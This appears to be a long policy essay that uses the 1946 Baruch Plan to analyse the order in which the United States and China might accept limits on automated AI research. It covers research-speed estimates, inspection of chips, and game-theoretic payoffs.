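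More work by agents does not speed up progress proportionally, because the tasks they do badly become the bottleneck. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure progress directly. After its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, METR judged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

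"Twice as fast" refers to the models' abilities, and the researchers' own work must have sped up much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. If overall progress doubles without extra computing power, researchers must be finding better methods two to three times as fast. They also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts today's figure at around ten. This depends on a very simple model of research, but it shows that a treaty limiting research "speed" would have to specify whether it means the speed of model improvement,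 of finding better methods, or of researchers' labour.

Other measurements are narrower. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either an older or a newer Claude model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment covered a single task and had no group working without AI. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but some of his colleagues disagree.

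Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence from a new test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares popular extrapolations with the companies' own records and finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations imply agents can handle tasks 33 times as long as those they actually handle inside OpenAI. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of full automation next year, but it does not contradict a doubling of progress now.

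The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) challenges METR's finding more directly in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun that year and still active. The writer points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced a new training method for reasoning. Nobody attributed that speedup to coding agents, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later. METR's estimate does fall from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate when it includes every developer's models. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling is the best current estimate for one company, and a tripling is at the top of the plausible range.

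### How far ahead the leader is

The United States leads China, its closest rival, but estimates of the gap vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* (Stenlund, 2026) put the gap at four months in July 2026. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap might widen to as much as nine months, partly because of American export controls on chips.

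Analysts also compare test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6 per cent behind American ones in June 2026, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages can't be converted into a lead in months, because the last few points on a test can be the hardest to gain.

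All these comparisons may miss the best models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than the ones they have released. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, the American lead is longer than it looks.

A lead in models is also different from a lead in research automation. The Chinese figures cover finished models, not how much Chinese developers use agents in their own research. A developer with slightly weaker agents might get nearly the same speed-up from them, or much less because it has fewer chips to run them on. Six months is a reasonable round figure for the American lead in models, but projecting the gap forward requires assuming a research speed for China.

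### The schedule of 1946, with chips in place of uranium

The schedule below is hypothetical. None of the AI proposals discussed in this section comes from a government or reports that a government has asked for these terms. The fallback positions are inferences, as they were for the American and Soviet plans.

| Step | Counterpart in 1946 | The rival loses | The leader keeps | Rival's fallback | Leader's fallback |
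|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare and inspect the rival's computing sites | Survey of uranium | Secrecy about its chips and about other work at the same sites | Secrecy about its own sites | Its chips and research, at known addresses | Its lead, plus a map of the rival's sites |
| Cap the rival's automated research | Transfer of dangerous plants to the Authority | Research speed | Research at full speed | Chips and staff, so it can restart quickly from further behind | A longer lead |
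| Confirm compliance | Certifying that a stage is complete | Time, and some secrets about its methods | Research at full speed | The same, from further behind still | Its longest lead, and some knowledge of the rival's methods |
| Limit the leader's research | End of bomb-making and disposal of the bombs | Nothing new | The models and methods it already has | A restart from far behind | A restart from far ahead |

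Inspectors would count chips instead of uranium, because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, describe how inspectors could find them through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Under their draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. They want this for every country, but a leader could demand the same methods for its rival alone.

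Like the Soviet mines, the sites would stay known after the deal collapsed. The leader could use the list to plan sabotage or work out which suppliers had evaded its export controls.

The cap would be harder to design than the survey. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The computing power it used for that class of model in one kind of training fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which made up about 85 per cent of the drop. A limit on one kind of research may mostly shift computing power to another. The leader would probably ask for a cap on nearly all of the rival's AI research, much as Baruch wanted to end all national research on atomic explosives. The rival would have to give up much more under a broad cap than under a narrow one.

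To confirm compliance, inspectors would have to judge how fast the rival's research was going. METR has attempted something similar at Anthropic, where it had the company's cooperation, internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. It still could not rule out a speed-up as small as 1.3 times or as large as 3 times. An inspector with that margin of error could hardly certify that a country was holding its research to the old speed. Inputs, such as the number of chips running agents, would be easier to check, although a clever team can do more with the same chips.

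Inspectors would also learn information that could help competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An American company was willing to show this evidence to an American nonprofit but not to publish it. If the rival were bound first, China would have to show the same kind of evidence to inspectors it might suspect of working for the leader. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict, in which inspection thorough enough to detect cheating also reveals too much.

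At the final step, the leader would give up less than the United States would have under Baruch's 1946 plan, which would have left the country with no atomic bombs. A cap on the leader's research would stop its lead from growing, but the leader would still have the models it had already built and know how it built them. To match Baruch's last step, it would have to share those models or shut them down.

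### A lead that grows during the inspections

Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and its research runs at three times the old speed, meaning the speed before automation. The rival accepts a cap at the old speed while inspectors spend a year confirming that it is complying. In that year the leader does 36 months' worth of old-speed work and the rival does 12. The gap grows to

6 + 36 − 12 = 30 months of old-speed work.

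If the leader runs at *a* times the old speed and the rival at *b* times, a gap of *G* months becomes *G* + (*a* − *b*)*t* after *t* months. The table shows the gap after a year at different speeds.

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 9.6 months |
| 2 | 1 | 18 months |
| 3 | 1 | 30 months |
| 3 | 2 | 18 months |
| 3 | 3 | 6 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months |

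The first three rows use METR's low, central and high figures, which describe one company and may not hold for a whole country. The last row shows both sides capped from the start.

The example makes several other assumptions:

- The initial lead is six months of old-speed work. If the rival is instead where the leader was six calendar months ago, and the leader has run at triple speed since then, the gap is already 18 months of work and grows to 42.
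- The leader's speed stays constant. Cotra thinks that acceleration may feed on itself, which would widen the gap further, while a shortage of chips for experiments would narrow it.
- The rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice it could read published research, train its models on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal secrets.
- The cap works exactly, and the leader does not slow down before the year is over.

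How much of the growth in the gap comes from the deal depends on how fast the rival's research would have gone without it. If the rival would have stayed at the old speed, the gap would have reached 30 months without any agreement, so the cap added nothing that year. If the rival would have reached double speed, the gap would have been 18 months, so the cap added 12. If the rival would have matched the leader's speed, the cap added 24. The more a rival expects to automate its own research, the worse the offer looks to it, and the more the leader has to gain by making it.

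If the agreement broke down after a year, the rival could reach the leader's current position in ten months instead of 30 by working at triple speed. But the leader would have advanced further by then, and if both worked at the same speed, the gap would never close.

The growing gap also affects whether the leader keeps its promise. In the earlier calculation, a leader that valued the deal at 10, its lead at 4 and being deceived at −30 needed to be 85 per cent confident in its rival before giving up its lead. If a year of one-sided progress raised the value of the lead to 7, the leader would need to be about 93 per cent confident. But a longer lead also gives some protection against cheating. If the leader now valued being deceived at only −10, the figure would fall back to 85 per cent. A year of inspections might make the leader more confident, but the bigger lead would not by itself make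 it more willing to stop. A careful rival would take this into account before agreeing to go first.

The leader could reduce the problem by slowing down as the inspections progressed. If it dropped to double speed after three months and to the old speed after six, the gap at the end of the year would be 15 months.

### The rival's counter-demand

The rival would probably ask for an immediate ban on automated AI research in every country, with inspection to follow. Like Gromyko's convention, this would set the same rules for everyone but mainly restrict the leader. In the example, the leader's research would slow from three times the old speed to the old speed, and the gap would stay at six months. The rival would lose only whatever speed-up it had gained from its own agents.

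A rival could reasonably argue that the leader should be bound first. The leader's research is moving fastest, so if automated research is dangerous, the leader's is the most dangerous. Designing a system of inspection could take years, and the leader would pull further ahead in the meantime. OpenAI wrote in September that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that improves itself under human control. The rival could ask why research that the leader's own companies consider risky should continue for another year while inspectors examine others.

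A survey reported by EconoTimes suggests how much the leader would lose under a ban. Asked a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. A ban would also stop agents from working on safety. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers the need to build defences the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly. Kahn finds this circular, since the defences are largely against other powerful AI. A treaty could exempt safety research, but inspectors would have trouble telling it from other AI research, because the same agents and chips can do both.

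The main weakness of the ban is that nobody could tell whether countries were obeying it. A coding agent that improves an AI training program looks much like one that improves a banking app, and a company can run either on its own computers. The rival would also be at risk, because it could not tell whether American companies had stopped, and those companies have more chips and better agents to cheat with.

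If the ban collapsed, both sides could restart their agents almost at once. The leader would still have its models and roughly the same lead, provided it had detected any cheating in time.

### Whether a secret programme could catch up

The leader's best argument for being bound last is that it may be impossible to detect a rival's cheating in time. Suppose the leader stops automated research but continues ordinary research, while the rival secretly keeps automating and works at three times the ordinary speed. The rival gains two months of work every month, so it closes a six-month lead in three months. At double speed, it takes six months. If the leader stops all AI research, even a rival working at the ordinary speed catches up in six months. A government that believes automated research could soon produce a decisive military advantage would not want to discover the cheating in the fourth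 month, when a rival working at triple speed would already be ahead.

METR needed eleven weeks to estimate the speed of research at a single cooperating company. Inspectors in a foreign country would also have to look for undeclared sites, so three months is a thin margin. After a year of a rival-first order, the same secret programme would need 15 months to close a 30-month gap, and by then inspectors would probably have a good idea of where the rival's chips were.

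A secret programme might not reach triple speed, since it would have to hide its chips and could not recruit staff openly. But the leader cannot be sure of that, and if overtaken it might never catch up. The leader therefore has a stronger case than Baruch had when he demanded guarantees against war itself, because it can name a specific danger and judge roughly how much protection would be enough.

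The rival's best reply uses the same arithmetic. If three months of warning is too little and six would be enough, the leader needs a 12-month lead. If the cap bound only the rival, the leader would gain the missing six months of work in three. The leader's fear of a secret programme might therefore justify a three-month head start, but hardly a year in which the gap grows fivefold. If inspectors need the whole year, the leader can slow down once its lead is large enough.

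The rival also has to worry that the leader will run a secret programme. Under the schedule, inspectors can enter the leader's sites only at the last step, when the leader is 30 months ahead. If the leader then cheated, the rival would have no map of its computing sites, no practice in inspecting them and little chance of catching up. A leader that sincerely wanted the deal could let inspectors in from the first day, even while its research continued. It would give up some secrets, but its research would not slow down, so refusing would suggest that it was not sincere.

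The leader has a good case for keeping a margin until inspection works, but not for letting the margin grow without limit or keeping its own sites closed. The two governments would probably disagree at first about how large the margin should be, because neither would know the other's true research speed until they inspected each other.

### What people have proposed

Several writers have suggested how the United States should deal with China over advanced AI, but they differ widely on who would accept limits first.

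Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies build a clear lead in AI by developing it quickly and trying to keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually its adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer. This order binds the rival first, and the leader does not promise to limit its own research even at the end. Scher and colleagues class the essay with plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents".

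Amodei has since become more worried about speed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in September 2026 Amodei urged AI companies to slow down. His first concern was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work to develop their successors. Such a slowdown would restrain his own company along with its competitors, whereas the 2024 plan was to move quickly and hold others back. But a call to companies does not settle what the American and Chinese governments should ask of each other.

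In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would reach superintelligence first. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. He doubted that an earlier treaty would hold, because a country that broke out of it could quickly gain a decisive advantage. His plan relies on China having no better option, so it requires little Chinese trust in the United States. But a government that expected to end up in that position would have strong reason to speed up its own work or sabotage American projects before then.

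In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that if one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project to disable it, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by attacking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it could keep the great powers from racing. The arrangement has no sequence of concessions to dispute. The threat applies to every state, but in practice it restrains the leader first, because the leader is closest to dominance. It also works only if each side can find the other's data centres. A survey of the rival's sites alone would weaken the rival, because the leader would gain a list of targets and keep its own sites hidden.

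Pachocki asked for limits without saying which country should go first. In the September essay that Kahn describes, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies adopted shared safety standards. He wanted companies' own safety policies to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. He also called international coordination a top priority for governments.

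Of these proposals, only the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would bind the United States and China at the same time under detailed rules. The two countries would lead a coalition and govern it through a joint council. Both would stop training new models with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. They would need approval for anything above 10²², and inspectors in both countries would have continuous access to the chips.

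The draft also restricts research into better methods. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year, so a limit on training alone would soon allow dangerous models. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

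They admit that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that verification might leak secrets. To accept this, an American government would have to fear AI itself more than losing its lead to China, and they wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter limits as political support grows. This resembles the stages of the 1946 Baruch Plan, except that both countries would take each step together.

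Under the simultaneous schedule, research slows in both countries at once, so the lead stays near six months instead of growing. A secret programme would still be a danger. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject a system in which countries volunteer their chips for monitoring.

Their timing may already be a problem. They wanted the halt to come before companies had AI that could substantially automate AI research. After that, they wrote, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, with more invasive inspections. OpenAI's agents cannot yet run a research programme by themselves, but they complete nearly half of the shorter tasks its researchers give them. If the two governments began negotiating now, inspectors would probably have to check what the agents in each data centre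 were working on, which both countries would find harder to accept than a count of their chips.

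## Where the comparison between atomic bombs and AI research breaks down

Replacing uranium with chips in the Baruch Plan shows who would be exposed at each step, but AI research differs from bomb-making in ways that change what each side would lose by accepting limits first. Some of these differences would make it easier for the rival to go first than it was in 1946, and others would make it harder.

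### How writers on AI use the Baruch Plan

The fullest comparison is by Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the years 1943 to 1951 for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They chose that period because officials took the bomb seriously from the start, did not know where it would lead, and had to make policy while the science moved fast and countries competed. They also listed ways in which AI is different:

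- Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments owned and paid for early atomic technology.
- AI is more public, more international and already important to the economy.
- Its dangers are harder to see, and its accidents are probably harder to prevent.
- Outsiders can check nuclear activity more easily.
- More nuclear weapons add little once a country can strike back after any attack, but AI has no obvious ceiling of this kind.

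The negotiators of 1946 had also just seen two cities destroyed. Governments may have to decide about AI without such a plain demonstration.

Parts of the list are less accurate than they were in 2021. Leading companies now guard their methods closely, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought the great powers at the time were less at odds than the United States and the Soviet Union had been. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a widespread American belief that a race with China has already begun, although they say China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first.

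*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz sorts them into four groups, only one of which deals mainly with the 1940s. Many of the works are about later institutions such as the IAEA. The search covered only work in English, which is a serious gap for anyone asking what China would accept.

According to Hatz, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that a proposal that locks in one nation's technological lead will not look fair to that nation's rivals.

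Soviet officials complained about American dominance in private as well as in public. But Stalin probably wanted a bomb however fair the plan looked, and countries sometimes accept terms they think are unfair. The Non-Proliferation Treaty locked in the lead of five states, and nearly every country joined. Boudreaux and colleagues explain that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. This explains why the superpowers supported the treaty, but most other members had no bomb project to give up. The warning about fairness therefore applies mainly to a rival that could catch up, such as China.

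Critics often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. Hatz replies that much of the comparison's value does not depend on close similarity, because people also use it to borrow concepts or learn what would fail. That is a good defence of the literature as a whole, but predicting whether a rival would agree to be bound first requires similarity, because the answer depends on what the rival would lose.

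### A short lead over a nuclear-armed rival

The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs in 1946, whereas a country six months behind in AI has models nearly as good as the leader's. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* draws the same contrast between nuclear weapons, which a country either has or does not have, and AI, whose strategic value rises by degrees.

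A short lead makes racing more attractive to the rival, because it has a better chance of catching up. But it also makes betrayal less harmful, because falling a few more months behind is less dangerous than facing bombs with none of its own. In the earlier example, a rival that valued the deal at 10, racing at 0 and betrayal at −30 needed to be 75 per cent confident that the leader would keep the deal. If racing is worth 5 and betrayal −15, it needs to be 80 per cent confident, so the two effects nearly cancel out.

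China also has nuclear weapons. James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even very advanced AI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike, or block all its missiles. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, keep its systems off networks or find other ways to deliver its bombs. If he is right, a country whose rival broke the agreement could fall far behind in AI without becoming defenceless, so accepting limits first is less frightening than it was for the Soviet Union.

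Rendall and colleagues report that other analysts worry AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Fearon's argument would not reassure a Chinese government that expected a disarming strike.

When the leading country is only slightly ahead, nobody can be sure who will reach superintelligence first. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. The agreement has to come before either country wins, because the winner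 would no longer have a reason to share.

The United States and the Soviet Union could not have made this bargain in 1946, because the United States already had the bomb. The bargain works only while the outcome is uncertain. Binding the rival first would make the leader more likely to win from the first day, so the bargain suits limits that bind both countries at once. It would also need a way to hold the winner to its promise, which is the commitment problem again.

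### Weapons in storage and research that compounds

The American arsenal grew too, from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 in 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. A Soviet government that had stopped its project and waited would also have fallen further behind the United States. But having more bombs did not make the next one easier to build, whereas better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI.

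The Soviet Union could also hope that the American lead would matter little once it had enough weapons of its own to retaliate. A country that had capped its AI research for a year might never reach a point where its rival's lead mattered little. For this reason, and because the gap in the earlier example grew from six months to 30 months, an order that binds the rival first is much harder to accept than it was in 1946.

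Waiting is harder for the rival if AI progress compounds strongly. Rendall and colleagues think that coding agents may already be an early stage of this compounding. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change the economy. If the sceptics are right, the rival would lose less by waiting a year.

Limits on automated AI research are easier to trade in small steps than bombs were. In an *interleaved schedule*, both sides split their concessions into small parts and alternate or match them. The United States had too few bombs in 1946 to do this with bombs alone. A leader in AI could cut the computing power it gives to automated research by a tenth, wait for its rival's next step, and cut again. It could also reverse a cut quickly if the rival cheated. The leader would therefore have less excuse than Baruch had for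 leaving its own concessions to the end.

### Private developers

Truman could offer to give up the American bombs because his government owned them. An American president who wanted to limit AI research would need legal power over private companies, and lawsuits, lobbying or elections could take that power away. Mueller notes that the American government has limited influence over the AI industry, which may resist even security measures if it sees no need for them. A rival should therefore trust an American promise to limit AI research less than it would if the government owned the technology.

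If the rival were bound first, the leader's companies would gain from the early steps, which hold back their foreign competitors, and lose from the final step, when the limits reach them too. They would have good reason to support the agreement until then. The leader could make its promise more believable by passing limits on its companies in advance that would take effect automatically once inspectors certified that the rival had complied. The United States and the European Union prepared Iran's sanctions relief in much the same way.

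Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think companies could help. They propose "AI cartels", in which leading states and companies would set standards that keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies have joined restrictive groups before because membership let them earn more, kept valuable markets open to them or brought government help with compliance costs. But these standards would govern how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies improve it. A company has much less to gain from a limit on its own research, so on balance private ownership makes it harder for a rival to accept limits first.

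### Inspecting computing sites

Analysts can count planes and missiles, but their tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI systems are so alike that a state can hide one behind the other. Inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would expose the state's algorithms, training data and uses of AI, and might reveal its industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Atomic energy had hardly any commercial use in 1946, so atomic plants held fewer commercial secrets. A large computing site may serve banks and hospitals as well as AI researchers, so a rival that opened its sites first would expose part of its economy.

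Other writers are more hopeful. Hatz cites a 2023 paper by Baker, who argues that AI treaties might become no harder to verify than nuclear ones if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 study is also in the review, point out that governments have some control over advanced chips because the supply chain is concentrated, but that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that a nuclear-style system may suit AI that is dangerous, needs substantial resources and depends on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. If researchers learn to build dangerous systems with few chips, such systems will no longer meet the second condition.

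The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 also relied heavily on a technical method, "denaturing", to separate safe work from dangerous work. Denaturing meant mixing another isotope into reactor fuel so that it could still produce power but would not readily make a bomb. Groves and other critics called this impractical soon after the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe write that later experience has not supported the idea. Vaynman and Volpe want military AI to carry technical markers or run on distinct hardware. These methods may work better than denaturing, but a rival that opened its sites first would be relying on them before anyone had tested them.

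Nuclear inspectors had no ready-made boundary either. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory*, writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the peaceful uses of nuclear technology ended. Governments negotiated the boundary and adopted the safeguards they could agree on, which were not always the strongest. They could do the same for AI, but until they do, inspection would burden the rival more than it would have burdened the Soviet Union, leaving aside the foreign travel through closed territory that Stalin disliked.

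### Models that a thief can copy

A stolen bomb design is of little use without uranium or plutonium, but someone who steals a copy of an AI model can run it immediately if they have enough chips.

Keeping secrets was hard even in 1945. That August the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project. Groves supported publication, partly to show what people could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. For the second edition, Groves removed a passage about an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors, but Soviet readers found it by comparing the two editions.

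If AI ideas and models leak as easily as atomic secrets did, a rival that accepts a cap would fall less far behind than the simple arithmetic suggests, and the waiting period would be easier for it to bear. Toby Ord, whose 2022 study Hatz summarises, argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

But easy copying also makes the leader's last step very hard to verify. If the leader promised to delete its best models, it could keep copies on a few disks that no inspector would find. The United States could have hidden bombs too, but each one contained material that a large plant had to produce, so inspectors would at least have had production records to check. An AI treaty would have to rely on controlling the chips that run the models. The difficulty of verifying the last step probably matters more to the rival than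 the relief during the wait, because the rival is waiting for that step.

### When the leader's own research is dangerous

A stored bomb does no harm unless somebody uses it or has an accident with it. American officials in 1946 mainly feared other countries' bombs, so keeping their own seemed safe. When they considered halting production, they thought about how it would look to the Soviet government and the public.

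Advanced AI may also endanger the country that builds it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country in an AI race, as in other arms races, risks losing the race or starting a war, but that people also risk losing control of systems far more intelligent than themselves. Losing control could threaten the winner's survival along with everyone else's.

Stopping would then have some value to the leader even if the rival carried on. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when that value is large enough. In their model, two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Each country's best choice depends on the size of the lead, how much more the winner gets than the loser, how certain the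 countries are about what it takes to build superintelligence, and how bad they think a catastrophe would be. The model has four possible outcomes:

- Both countries pause, because catastrophe looks so bad that racing is not worth it.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would rather pause together than race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.
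- The leader pauses for its own safety, and the rival races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Shared danger also changes how confident the leader must be before it agrees to stop first. In the earlier example, a leader that valued the deal at 10, its lead at 4 and being deceived at −30 needed to be 85 per cent confident in its rival. Now suppose that automated research carries a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −100, whichever country does it, and that a completed deal removes the danger. The lead is then worth

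0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 100 = −11.6.

If the rival deceives the leader, the leader's expected payoff is 0.85 × (−30) − 0.15 × 100 = −40.5, because the rival's secret research is dangerous too. The leader now needs to be only about 57 per cent (28.9/50.5) confident that the rival will comply. The table gives the result for other illustrative assumptions.

| Where the danger comes from | Confidence needed if catastrophe is worth −100 | If it is worth −300 |
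|---|---|---|
| No danger from AI itself | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 15 per cent, whichever country does the research | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| A separate 15 per cent from each country that does it | 0.31 | None: the leader stops anyway |
| 15 per cent from the leader's research, 30 per cent from the rival's secret research | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The leader stops its research regardless of what the rival does only if catastrophe is far worse than being deceived and the leader's research adds danger that would not exist if the rival worked alone. If the danger comes only from the first superintelligent system, and the rival would build one anyway, the leader's pause mostly changes who builds it.

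The same danger could make the rival more willing to go first. If it thinks the leader's research carries the same 15 per cent risk, with catastrophe again worth −100, the confidence it needs to go first falls from 75 per cent to about 50. But if the rival went first, the fastest research would continue until the last step, so the rival would accept limits while much of the danger remained. Shared danger makes an agreement more attractive to both countries, but it gives the leader less reason to insist on going last.

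The leader's own safety reasons for stopping also weaken its bargaining position, because a rival that expects it to stop anyway may prefer to wait and give up nothing. Stopping may not win the leader much goodwill either, since Mueller warns that restraint may do little to change a rival's existing suspicions.

Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited now but growing as people become more worried about AI. They cite polls in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a ban. American opinion is also weak evidence of what the Chinese government fears. But Zaidi and Dafoe also thought the 1946 talks might have succeeded if policymakers had been radically more concerned about an arms race.

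### The case for staying ahead

Others accept that advanced AI is dangerous and conclude that the leading country should stay ahead. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) argues from atomic history that the United States should adopt clear federal rules to secure its leadership and manage the spread of AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

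A country that is well ahead has time to work on safety, but one that is barely ahead may feel that it has to cut corners. The model by Roussel and colleagues supports this, since both countries are most likely to race when they are nearly level. Hatz reports that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) similarly found closely matched competitors to be especially dangerous. If the leader is also more careful than its rival, it has another reason not to stop first. In the last row of the table, where the rival's research is twice as dangerous, the leader never accepts less than 50 per cent confidence, however bad the catastrophe.

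Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither country knows what the other can do, so faster and more open development might make war less likely. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is dangerous because competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. His criticism also makes it harder to assume that the leader is more careful than its rivals.

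A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down, because a leader that keeps working at full speed to stay in front gains no extra time for safety work. If Ord is right about leaks, the lead may also disappear before the leader uses it, and Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee an American victory. Stafford and colleagues found that more safety work can encourage developers to deploy immature systems sooner, so it may help less than expected.

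The argument for a margin still holds despite these objections, because a leader with a careless rival has good reason to ask for some early limits on that rival. But unless the leader commits in advance to slowing down, the rival cannot tell whether the leader wants time for safety or simply wants to win.

### What one failed negotiation can prove

Zaidi and Dafoe treat the 1946 negotiations as a single observation. One large shock could have changed the result, so they advise readers to learn mainly from how officials formed beliefs and made decisions, rather than from the failure of the talks. Scher and colleagues are similarly cautious about successful treaties, which they cite as proof that governments can carry out a plan, but not that the plan will be effective. The failure in 1946 is no more conclusive, since governments rejected particular terms at a particularly bad time.

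The table separates what the documents of the 1940s support from what depends on AI being similar.

| Claim | Evidence from the 1940s | Basis for applying it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| A leader's officials try to protect its position at every step | Strong: the consultants' published promise and the notes of the August 1946 meeting | Resemblance: today's officials may think the same way |
| A rival objects when the leader's turn has no date | Strong on what Soviet delegates said, weaker on how much it mattered to Stalin | Resemblance: China may object for the same reason |
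| A fairer order would have saved the talks | None, because nobody tried one | None |
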